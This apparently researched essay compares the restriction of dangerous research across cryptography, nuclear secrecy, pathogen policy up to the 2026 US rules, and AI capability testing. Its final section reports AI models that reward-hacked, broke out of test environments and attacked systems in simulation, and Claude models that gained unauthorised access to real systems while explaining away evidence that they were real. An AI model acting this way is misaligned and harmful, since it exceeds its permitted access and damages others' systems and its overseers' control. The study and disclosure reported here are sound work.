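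The value of the field was foreseeable, however. In 1977 Hellman wrote that the spread of computers was creating a commercial need for strong codes, and that poor ones would threaten national security. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), a study for a government department, analysed the growing private need for codes. Inman had not thought about this need until he went to California and asked the researchers. The NSA's job was to read foreign messages, so it noticed the danger to that job sooner than it noticed how strong codes could benefit a bank. A panel that included someone from the computer industry might have made a better forecast.

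Inman later recalled that foreign buyers adopted the new codes much more slowly than he had expected, so the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. When asked if he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly the researchers could make good codes available. Judging by the public record, the attempt to restrict the academics was a mistake, though much of the evidence about lost intelligence is presumably still secret.

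The outcome also does not show what would have happened without any restrictions. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, describes how officials turned to controlling the sale of code systems once the academics had won. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) adds that export rules still covered technical data and that the government had applied them to talks at open scientific meetings. The NSA also persuaded IBM to weaken a standard that many banks later used, shortening its keys from 64 bits to 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker had 256 times fewer to try. These measures may have prevented some of the harm the NSA feared.

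Hellman has also expressed regret, saying that in the heat of the dispute he stopped asking what was right and thought about the impact he could have. He was correct about the value of his work, but he too had a stake in the outcome.

### Nuclear weapons

Inman wanted to imitate the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The Act restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified them, so no official has to decide that a particular fact is dangerous. On a literal reading, an idea about bomb design is secret from the moment someone has it, even if that person works at home and has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Of all the restrictions discussed here, this one comes closest to refusing a topic in advance.

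Physicists tried to keep nuclear research secret before any law required it. Time's *Doomsday* compares the 1974 pause in biology with an appeal in 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data. A group in Paris published anyway, but from 1940 American physicists withheld important papers. Meanwhile, German scientists tested graphite as a material for reactors, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, and chose a material much harder to obtain. An unpublished American result could have corrected their mistake. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project, but it is one of the few cases in which withholding a result may have kept a weapon from a murderous government.

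After the Second World War, the main fear was that other countries would build nuclear weapons. Secrecy did not prevent this. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 with the help of spies, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources alone, and its experts judged the design credible. Most countries without nuclear weapons lack the special materials needed to build them or do not want the weapons. It is therefore hard to tell how much restricting knowledge, as opposed to controlling materials, has limited their spread. One drawback of the restrictions was that they kept parts of the research on using lasers to produce fusion energy secret for decades, because it overlapped with weapons design.

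The born-secret rule reached a court in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced it together from unclassified sources and interviews, and he argued that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. The magazine refused the government's offer to help rewrite the technical passages, and Judge Robert Warren barred publication. He accepted that the article was not a set of instructions anyone could follow at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get the weapon sooner. He reasoned that wrongly barring the article would seriously damage free speech, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war that would leave nobody to speak freely.

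Warren's argument resembles the approval rule with an enormous H, but the size of the possible harm justifies a restriction only if the restriction would prevent some of that harm. Morland had worked from open sources, so a country able to build a hydrogen bomb could have repeated his research. During the case, another researcher found secret weapons reports on the open shelves of a government laboratory's library. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a computer programmer's letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No public evidence links any country's weapons programme to the article.

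The injunction therefore looks like a mistake, although that doesn't mean every nuclear secret is worthless. It also drew the world's attention to the article, and the government's court papers helped confirm that Morland was broadly right. A political motive is harder to rule out here than in the biology cases, because the article criticised the secrecy that officials were defending. Under Scanlon's distinction, a court could have banned the technical passages while protecting the criticism. Morland would have answered that readers had no reason to believe his criticism unless they could see that he had found the secret himself.

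### A botulinum sequence

In the botulinum case, scientists imposed a much smaller restriction on themselves by withholding the sequence of an apparently new type of the toxin until 2015. Botulinum toxin is the most lethal toxin known, and anyone who could make this type from a published sequence would have had a poison with no treatment. Evans and colleagues compare the decision to a restriction on the time and place of speech, since it only postponed publication.

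Later research found that the toxin was a hybrid, with parts resembling two known types, and that the antitoxin for one of them worked against it. The estimate of danger had been too high, as it had been for recombinant DNA. Withholding the sequence still looks reasonable, because publication could not have been undone if an antitoxin had really been missing, while the delay lasted only until researchers had answered that question. In the meantime, other scientists could not check the claim against the sequence, which is a real drawback when the claim is wrong. The case also provides little evidence about biased gatekeepers, because the people who withheld the information were the ones who most wanted credit for it.

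### Mirror life

Scientists have gone further with mirror life, asking each other to stop work on it before it exists. Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life uses one form of the building blocks of proteins and one form of the sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody can build one yet, and in 2024 experts thought it would take at least a decade.

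In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences often recognise molecules by their shape. The viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise it either, so if it found enough food, it might spread without limit. One of the scientists, the biologist Kate Adamala, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell. The group asked researchers not to try to make a mirror bacterium and funders not to pay for it, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe. They did not want to stop research on separate mirror molecules, some of which may become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

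Since then scientists have met in Paris, Manchester and elsewhere to discuss which research should be off limits. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics advisers recommended a worldwide moratorium. Ting Zhu, who studies mirror molecules in China, has objected that a whole mirror cell is still far out of reach and that fear of it should not hold up work on the molecules. The American government included mirror organisms in its ban on high-risk biology, which Cobb (2026) dates to 28 July 2026 in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*.

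Nobody knows yet whether the warning was right. The objection about biased gatekeepers is weaker than usual, because some of those who called for a halt were giving up their own research. The objection about foresight is more serious. The signatories of the 1974 letter were also leading experts on the techniques they feared, and they were largely mistaken, so alarm among experts does not prove that research is dangerous.

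Mirror bacteria differ from the recombinant DNA of 1974 in two important ways. Biologists could test recombinant DNA step by step in weakened bacteria and relax the rules as they learned, whereas the most direct test of a mirror bacterium would be to make one. Researchers can still study how immune cells respond to separate mirror molecules, but this might not show how a whole organism would behave in a forest or a human body. The second difference is that the proposed benefits come mainly from the molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. Wrongly rejecting mirror-cell research would therefore forgo fewer benefits than a permanent ban on recombinant DNA would have, unless mirror cells have a use that nobody has thought of.

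### Disasters prevented and discoveries lost

Scientists overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA and the botulinum toxin, and the NSA and Judge Warren seem to have been wrong about cryptography and *The Progressive*. But these cases can't be used to estimate how often people who restrict knowledge are mistaken, because whether a case comes to public attention depends on how it turned out.

Judging past restrictions by the ones that were later lifted can overstate how often they were mistakes. Suppose governments impose 100 restrictions, of which 60 are justified and 40 are mistakes. As evidence comes in, they lift 30 of the mistaken ones and, through carelessness or pressure, 3 of the justified ones. A historian can examine only the 33 topics that researchers are now free to study. The restriction was a mistake for 30 of those topics, or 91%, compared with 40% of the original 100. Most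 of the justified restrictions remain in force, so the knowledge they cover is still missing or secret, and if one of them prevented a massacre, the historian has no event to study.

As critics point out, discoveries lost to mistaken refusals go unseen too. The disputes over cryptography became public because Hellman had a university lawyer and sympathetic press coverage, and Davida had colleagues who protested. Most scientists who lose a grant have no such help. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that Inman also got the Office of Naval Research to agree to coordinate its grants with the NSA. Funders often do not have to explain a refusal, so nobody can tell how many proposals failed because of that agreement.

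A good safety record is not conclusive evidence that research is safe. If 10,000 experiments have caused no epidemic, the risk per experiment may be zero, but it could also be 1 in 10,000. At that risk, there would be about a 37% chance of no epidemic in 10,000 experiments, and the next 10,000 would cause one on average. The safety record of recombinant DNA experiments is reassuring because biologists have done a very large number of them and have learned why most are harmless. But containment rules may have prevented some accidents, and the record provides little evidence about the experiments that scientists agreed to put off.

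Even a full list of restrictions would not be enough to judge whether they were justified. American patent officials count their secrecy orders, and more than 5,000 are in force, but outsiders cannot read the inventions they cover. Outsiders can judge an order only after officials lift it, which officials are most likely to do once they no longer think the invention is dangerous.

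## Pre-approval of dangerous pathogen research

The American rules on dangerous pathogens are public, unlike inventions under patent secrecy orders. Since July 2026 they have come close to topic pre-approval. The federal government will not pay for research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and a single federal panel must review research that might do so before an agency funds it. Twenty years earlier, the government mostly reviewed such work when it was ready for publication.

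### From papers to experiments

In 2004 a National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they began, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more contagious. The Fink report recommended that universities' existing biosafety committees do the reviewing, and that scientists and journals decide for themselves what to publish. The government created the advisory board the report proposed, which became the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), but did not make advance review of the seven kinds compulsory, so the first hard cases reached the board as finished papers.

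In 2005, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed a paper on the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. Scientists had reconstructed the virus to find out why it was so deadly. The board supported publication. Because the virus had already been made, withholding the paper could have kept the method from readers but could not have reduced the risk of a laboratory accident.

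The board faced the same problem in 2011 with H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Two NIH-funded teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. The board first advised the journals to leave out details. It changed its mind in March 2012 after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared in full that year. Wain-Hobson (2026) objects in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand, and that the government commissioned a large study only after the controversy began. He writes for Biosafety Now, which campaigns against this kind of research, but the board certainly reviewed the work only after the experiments were done.

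Epstein's (2025) *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces the later American rules to these two papers. A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the dual-use research they funded. An agency could ask for a plan to reduce the risks, and could classify the research or end its funding if milder measures were inadequate (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, reported that scientists seeking federal money for certain experiments with H5N1 or 14 other agents had to meet new requirements, and that flu researchers were resuming work after a voluntary moratorium. A further policy in September 2014 gave universities part of the reviewing, and researchers had to alert their institutions to possible dual-use problems (The Scientist,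 *Dangerous Research Regs Released*).

In October 2014, three months after NIH dismissed the NSABB's remaining original members, the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. From then on, the main US control on this research applied before experiments began.

### Four projects in seven years

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted a new review process. HHS agencies had to refer a proposal to a department-level panel if they "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential.

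By July 2025 NIH had referred four projects for review, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three became acceptable for funding after changes or cuts, and the fourth got no money. In two cases the review panel recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, but found no safer method that could feasibly have answered the same question. All four projects had already passed NIH's scientific peer review, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the public record kept by ASPR, the HHS office that coordinates the reviews. Two dated from 2013 and had been subject to the 2014 pause.

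Four referrals in more than seven years could mean that such research is rare, or that agencies seldom recognised it. GAO had already found in 2023 that officials could interpret the referral rule's phrase "reasonably anticipated" subjectively and inconsistently, so HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should (*HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*, Becker's Hospital Review).

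The count also leaves out applicants who avoided the panel. A committee at NIH's infectious disease institute told applicants their options, which included department review, changing or removing the worrying part of the proposal, and submitting a different one. Nobody has published how many changed their plans. Some of those changes presumably made research safer, while others may have removed something useful.

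The benefits of this research are still in dispute. GAO interviewed eight experts, and seven said it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances only incremental. The experts split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses. According to some of GAO's written sources, the H5N1 papers were valuable because they identified the kinds of mutation that could let the virus spread between people. H5N1 has since reached American dairy cattle, and by December 2025 there were 41 confirmed human cases linked to commercial dairy herds. Researchers are checking the virus for dangerous changes, but GAO does not report whether the 2012 findings have made that easier.

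If experts cannot agree on the benefits more than a decade after the experiments, a panel could hardly have settled the question in advance, which supports the objection about foresight. But the harms are almost as uncertain. None of GAO's written sources identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such research, but one of the eight experts thought the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt".

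In May 2024 the government tried to improve the system with a policy that merged the dual-use and pandemic rules. The policy sent more studies to special review but was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long criticised federal oversight as too weak, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that the policy deserved an A minus, but he regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky research.

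That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement within 120 days. The replacement took more than 14 months. Kuiken (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, noted that the earlier policies still applied in the meantime. According to a University of Maine notice, NIH announced in June that it would end funding for dangerous gain-of-function projects run by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend funding for other such projects.

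### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date 20 July, and the White House released it eight days later. It lists seven outcomes of research on a biological agent:

- The agent becomes more harmful.
- Immunity or vaccination protects less well against it.
- It resists useful drugs or other protective measures, or becomes harder to detect.
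- It becomes more stable or spreads more easily.
- It infects different hosts or tissues.
- People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
- Researchers re-create an agent that was extinct or eradicated.

The 2012 policy used nearly the same seven categories but applied them only to 15 listed agents and toxins. The 2026 policy drops the list and covers any microbe or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or materials, or damage natural resources. A footnote adds mirror organisms to the first category.

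The policy covers a study only if it involves an outcome on the list and could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that stops hospitals working properly or a loss of trade in an important farm product. These consequences can include an information hazard, so a study could in principle qualify because of what readers might learn from it.

Research that meets this test is dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks or achieves one of the outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one. Federal agencies may not fund it. Research that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes is only potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after the federal panel reviews it. The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in foreign countries of concern, or with listed institutions and individuals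 abroad.

A rule against an experimental outcome is narrower than a ban on studying bird flu, because scientists may still compare natural viruses or test old blood samples. But some questions can't be answered by other methods, as the HHS panel found with two of its four projects, so the rule also prevents scientists from answering those questions.

### A bird flu proposal under the policy

The laboratory half of the virologist's bird flu study could make the virus more transmissible, an effect on the list, and a pandemic would be a significant consequence. No federal agency could therefore fund that half, however secure the laboratory was. The virologist could still take blood samples from poultry workers as a separate study if her ethics committee agreed.

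Suppose she replaces the prohibited half with a study testing a new drug against bird flu viruses that vets have collected from farms. She does not want a resistant virus, but one could emerge during the tests.

Before applying for money, the researcher must decide whether her study meets either definition and confirm her answer in writing. The policy directs her to consider many types of risk, including informational and even "epistemic" risks, but doesn't define "epistemic". She concludes that the study is potential dangerous gain-of-function research, so she must prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits with her university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The policy encourages universities to include members of the local community. A designated university official must certify, under penalty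 of law, that her application is truthful.

NIH then judges the application as usual. If it is considering funding the study, the researcher and the university committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. She might promise to stop a test at the first sign of resistance and to warn a journal before sending it a manuscript.

NIH passes these documents to the federal panel, which the policy calls the independent third-party review body. The panel should reply within 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable", and it may suggest changes to the experiments. It then sends a recommendation to NIH, which makes the funding decision. If the study goes ahead, the university committee must check at least once a year that she is following the plan. If she gets a result that may put the work in the prohibited category, she must stop immediately and tell the university and NIH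 within 24 hours.

If the government declared a public health emergency over bird flu and needed her drug study for its response, NIH could ask for an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days. Research critical to national security can also qualify. In either case, the potential benefits must exceed the potential risks.

If she had instead declared that the study carried no such potential, the panel might have checked, because it may audit a random sample of up to 25% of such declarations each year. A scientist who makes a false declaration can lose her current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. She can face the same penalty if she fails to recognise and report dangerous results that she did not expect. Her university may also be in violation because of what she did, so it too has reason to be careful.

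If she only modelled the virus on a computer, the policy would not prohibit the work unless it involved a foreign entity of concern. The rules would apply once she proposed to make a virus she had designed that way. This exception is odd in a policy that counts information hazards as harm, since someone else may be able to use a dangerous design even if its author never enters a laboratory. But it spares a great deal of harmless modelling from review. The White House will convene a group to monitor biology and artificial intelligence, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

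She could also look for private money. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must identify privately funded research of this kind and report it every year, but the policy only "strongly" encourages the university to prevent and stop any that is dangerous. An institution without federal money has no duty to do either, though failing to do so may hurt its chances of federal funding later. According to the policy, stopping the research everywhere in the United States would take a new law.

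### How large a risk is too large

Whether research is prohibited or potentially fundable depends on words that reviewers could interpret very differently. The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with "non-trivial" likelihood, and prohibits the work if the risk is "substantial", but it gives no figure for either term.

Suppose experts put the chance of a resistant virus in the drug study at 3%. A reviewer who considers anything above 1% substantial must reject the study. Another who sets the threshold at 10% may allow it with precautions. The two could disagree about whether the study is eligible for federal money even if they agreed on every fact.

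The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026), which represents many of the scientists affected, objects that the policy does not clearly separate the two categories. It argues that broad definitions and heavy penalties will stop research the country needs to prepare for infectious diseases, including work scientists already do safely under existing rules. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research, but he welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to American standards.

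The society represents people who would lose grants, but some supporters of stricter rules share its concern about wording. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying that the possible ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, suspects that the government wants to discourage infectious disease research in general. Scientists had also called the 2025 executive order vague, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported at the time, so the government had more than a year's warning.

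Vague wording and heavy penalties for misjudging risk add to the chilling effect, and researchers face no comparable penalty for being too cautious. Suppose the virologist values the drug study at 10, a study with no pathogens at 8, and losing federal money for five years at -200. If she sees a 2% chance that someone will later decide she misjudged the risk, the expected penalty is 4. That lowers the drug study's value to 6, so she will choose the study with no pathogens.

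The government gave up lists partly because they miss dangerous work on agents that nobody thought to include, but lists are easy to apply. When the government was considering a similar change, MITRE (2023), a nonprofit that advises federal agencies, warned that enforcement would become "much more subjective" and uneven. It pointed out that at some institutions one person oversees all the research and cannot be an expert on everything. The 2026 policy addresses this by requiring a committee of five, although a small college may struggle to find five qualified people with no stake in a colleague's work.

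*A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published by the research organisation RAND in September 2026, recommends that agencies adopt an open decision procedure for dangerous gain-of-function research, with defined, objective criteria that either experts or AI systems could use to review proposals. It is a working paper that RAND began on its own initiative, and it may not have had formal peer review. Clear criteria would reduce the chilling effect and make a biased refusal easier to spot. But they cannot predict what a study might lead to, and very precise criteria could miss a new kind of hazard, just as a list can.

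Criteria could also show how few studies the ban needs to affect. A review by Gene Godbold and colleagues, some of them from RAND, found that about 20,000 papers use "gain of function" in the title or abstract, but only 15 describe experiments that meet the federal criteria for dangerous gain of function research. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a summary of the review, adds in its subtitle that most dangerous research does not use the term, so the 15 papers are not a count of all dangerous experiments. The summary appeared a month before the new policy, whose definitions may cover more or fewer experiments.

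### Does the policy require a forecast of benefits?

The objection that nobody can foresee the value of research applies differently to the two categories. For prohibited research, the government has judged that the benefits of the whole category do not justify the risks "in any circumstance", so no panel estimates the benefits of a particular study. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defended this in a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by Nextgov. He wrote that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must assess risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders should be accountable for reporting them.

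In the earlier inequality, this amounts to saying that H is so much larger than B that nobody needs to estimate B case by case. That could be true of experiments that might start a pandemic, but it is much less plausible for everything the definition could cover, since a loss of trade in one farm product also counts as a significant consequence. The difference in harm between a cattle disease and a human pandemic is large enough to change which studies are worth refusing.

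Wain-Hobson makes the stronger claim that the benefits are close to zero. He points out that virologists have never predicted a pandemic, and that a coronavirus caused the first pandemic after the H5N1 experiments. This is a fair criticism of anyone who promised that the research would predict pandemics. But defenders also claimed other benefits, and one pandemic from another virus does not show that the H5N1 findings will never be useful.

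Someone must estimate the benefits of potential dangerous gain-of-function research. The scientist and her university do this first. They know the work best, but they also want the grant. The federal panel then reads their assessment, but its purpose under the policy is to make sure that the research is not of the prohibited kind. A footnote calls for weighing the possible contribution to drugs, vaccines and similar products against the harm. The virologist's drug study has an obvious benefit of that sort, but a study that might only explain how viruses adapt does not. Flexner thought nobody could foresee the uses of such work. The panel could still give it credit, but the policy does not require this.

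Supporters can answer that the policy explicitly allows the development of essential medical products and protection against biological weapons. That helps only when researchers already know which product their work will serve. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a worry among infectious disease and biosafety experts that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for new threats.

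### Who sits on the panel and who can challenge it

The federal panel will consist of officials and experts in fields including microbiology, medicine, ethics, biosecurity and law enforcement. Its members must have no conflicts of interest. The range of fields should make it harder for one profession's habits to dominate and help the panel notice both medical uses and security risks.

The panel's independence is less certain. The agencies that fund the research will set it up, and the policy does not specify who can appoint or dismiss its members or how long they will serve. The funding agencies could therefore have the same power over the panel that NIH had over the NSABB. The president's staff will also have final approval of every agency's implementation plan, and the White House budget office will receive scientists' declarations on the relevant proposals. A government would have several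 opportunities to block an embarrassing study, though it would have to describe the study as dangerous and get others to cooperate.

A missed deadline has the same effect as a refusal, because an agency may not fund the research until the panel has reviewed it. The panel's workload could be heavy. NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents on the old dual-use list. Many of these would not need the new review, but the new definition covers far more agents. If 200 proposals a year reached the panel, it would have to decide about four a week, whereas the old HHS panel reviewed four in more than seven years.

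The policy lets the public learn somewhat more than before. The panel must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out anything that would endanger security or reveal confidential information. It must also provide its members' names, though the policy does not specify to whom. GAO had asked HHS in 2023 to disclose more about the composition and expertise of its reviewers, and by December 2025 HHS had not done so. But the panel doesn't have to publish its reasons, or the criteria it is supposed to develop. An annual total of refusals would not show outsiders whether the panel treats similar proposals alike. White House officials may check a sample of studies for consistency between agencies, but they don't have to publish the results.

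The policy does not include a right of appeal. An applicant whose study the panel wrongly classified as prohibited could presumably revise it and reapply, and agencies could add a right of appeal in their own guidance. No one outside the government can challenge an approval either. Intelligence, defence and law enforcement agencies can give the panel information before it decides, which provides some check on approving too readily, but a town next to the laboratory has no similar right.

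Regulations from 2014 in Great Britain require anyone who wants to work with genetically modified microbes in the two highest risk classes to get official consent before starting, regardless of who funds the work. The authorities have 90 days to decide, or 45 if the laboratory already has consent for similar work. Applicants can appeal to a government minister.

The British authorities, however, assess only the danger to human health and the environment and whether the containment is good enough. They do not have to estimate a topic's scientific value or decide whether someone might misuse the published results, a question the main British research funders ask applicants to consider separately. The system therefore avoids much of the foresight objection and gives officials less room to block research because they dislike its conclusion politically. It also closes the American loophole for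 privately funded research. But the virologist could get permission for her original bird flu experiment by showing that the virus would not escape, even if the published result would help someone make a weapon.

### Whether the new system exists yet

The American panel was due within 90 days of the policy, or by 18 October 2026, and guidance from the agencies within 120 days, or by 17 November. Neither deadline had passed in the first week of October, and neither the panel nor the guidance seems to have been announced by then. Each deadline would be eight days later if counted from the policy's release on 28 July. The policy also contradicts itself, because its opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue their guidance, or until 16 January 2027. Universities have the same 180 days to set up their committees.

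The delay matters because it keeps research suspended. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, says that projects that may be dangerous gain-of-function research can go through the new process only once both the panel and the guidance are in place. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still said that the projects NIH had flagged in 2025 were paused. Some of them may be safe enough to fund, but nobody can approve them yet.

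## Approval of dangerous-capability research and red-teaming in AI

The American pathogen policy exempts most work done only on a computer. Researchers who study an AI system's dangerous capabilities usually need the company that owns it to approve their tests, but not their choice of topic. Anyone may study whether chatbots make it easier to produce a poison, for example, but testing this on an unreleased model requires access from the developer. Testing it on a released model may violate the terms of the researcher's account.

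If one company refuses to let a researcher test its model, she can test a rival's model, or one that anyone can download and run, so she can usually still study general questions about AI. But nobody can find out whether a particular model is dangerous by testing a different one, so for that question, refusing the test has almost the same effect as refusing the topic.

### Developers testing their own models

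Leading AI companies publish frontier safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying the most advanced models at an acceptable level. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first such policy that September. OpenAI (2026) bases its approach to the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The risk process in that document applies to models the company has released, and in some cases to internal use where a model might get around human oversight.

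These policies mostly treat the model as the hazard and testing as a safeguard. A biologist needs permission to do a dangerous experiment, whereas an AI developer does dangerous tests to decide whether it may release a model.

AI developers approve some of their own work in advance. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company vets the practice tasks on which it trains its models. By the spring, staff were creating tasks faster than they could check them, and some tasks rewarded cheating, which Anthropic had found to be a major cause of bad behaviour in models. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and required every repaired task to pass a new review before anyone trained a model on it. Human reviewers still approved some faulty tasks because they dismissed correct warnings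 from automated monitors as false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Anthropic also did an experiment that resembles gain-of-function research, deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating to see how it would behave. In simulations the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. A second AI model simulated the results of its actions, so they had no effect on real systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations, which suggests that faulty training tasks cause some of this behaviour. A virologist could no longer get federal money to make a virus more harmful in order to learn what makes viruses harmful, but Anthropic pays for its own research and could decide for itself whether to run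 the experiment.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

Developers also invite outsiders to test models before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits testers from two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British AI Security Institute, with materially improving the security of the company's systems. Outsiders who test hacking ability often get a more dangerous version of the model than ordinary customers use, with some safeguards removed because they would hide what the model can do.

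In 2026, AI models reached real computer systems outside the test during several cybersecurity evaluations. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to such systems. An outside partner had built the test environments, which were connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August, the AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing, in which it had deliberately given a Claude model internet access. OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure in July.

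In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that the earliest of the first three incidents had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

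A panel that reviewed the test plans in advance might not have prevented these incidents. In all four Anthropic incidents, the instructions told the model it had no internet access, so a reviewer who read them would have thought the test was contained. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. A reviewer could hardly have predicted this behavior from a proposal, but could have asked for proof that the environment was sealed.

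Most of the changes that followed were about containment. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and has since resumed them under new conditions. An organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards should now:

- isolate the test from the internet by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation;
- first have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment, under close human supervision;
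- confirm that the task can be solved, since a model with an impossible task may look for a solution elsewhere;
- tell the model which targets and actions are allowed;
- monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes beyond those limits.

Anthropic's August post called these "best practices", but its later assessment describes them as requirements for partners. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator will work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. None of this rules out a topic. An evaluator may still ask whether a model could break into a company's network, provided the model cannot break into a real one during the test. The approach resembles the British rules on genetically modified microbes, under which officials assess containment, not the value of the research.

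The developers also changed their internal rules. Anthropic kept some high-risk training tasks on hold until someone could manually review them, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold while it strengthened safeguards, and began rewriting safety rules it admitted were outdated.

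So far, developers decide for themselves whether they have met their own internal conditions. Outsiders have a larger role in investigating incidents afterwards. OpenAI has published a METR review of its incident, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, and Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents. METR's investigators will have wide access to transcripts, and employees may share confidential information with them. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only by mutual consent, though Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it needs. An investigation can embarrass a company into changing its practices, but it does not let METR block the next test.

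In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what AI systems can do. If such rules covered the approval of tests, a company's commercial interests would matter less. But the government would decide which tests to allow, so Wilholt's political argument against state control of research would apply.

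### Independent testers and the safe-harbour proposal

A researcher without an invitation can test only models that are already public. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies and found that the terms of service of popular systems prohibited much of the research that exposes flaws, such as getting around a chatbot's safeguards. The companies wrote these terms to deter misuse, but did not make clear when they would allow good-faith testing. They could close a researcher's account or sue, and only three of the seven seemed to have an appeals process.

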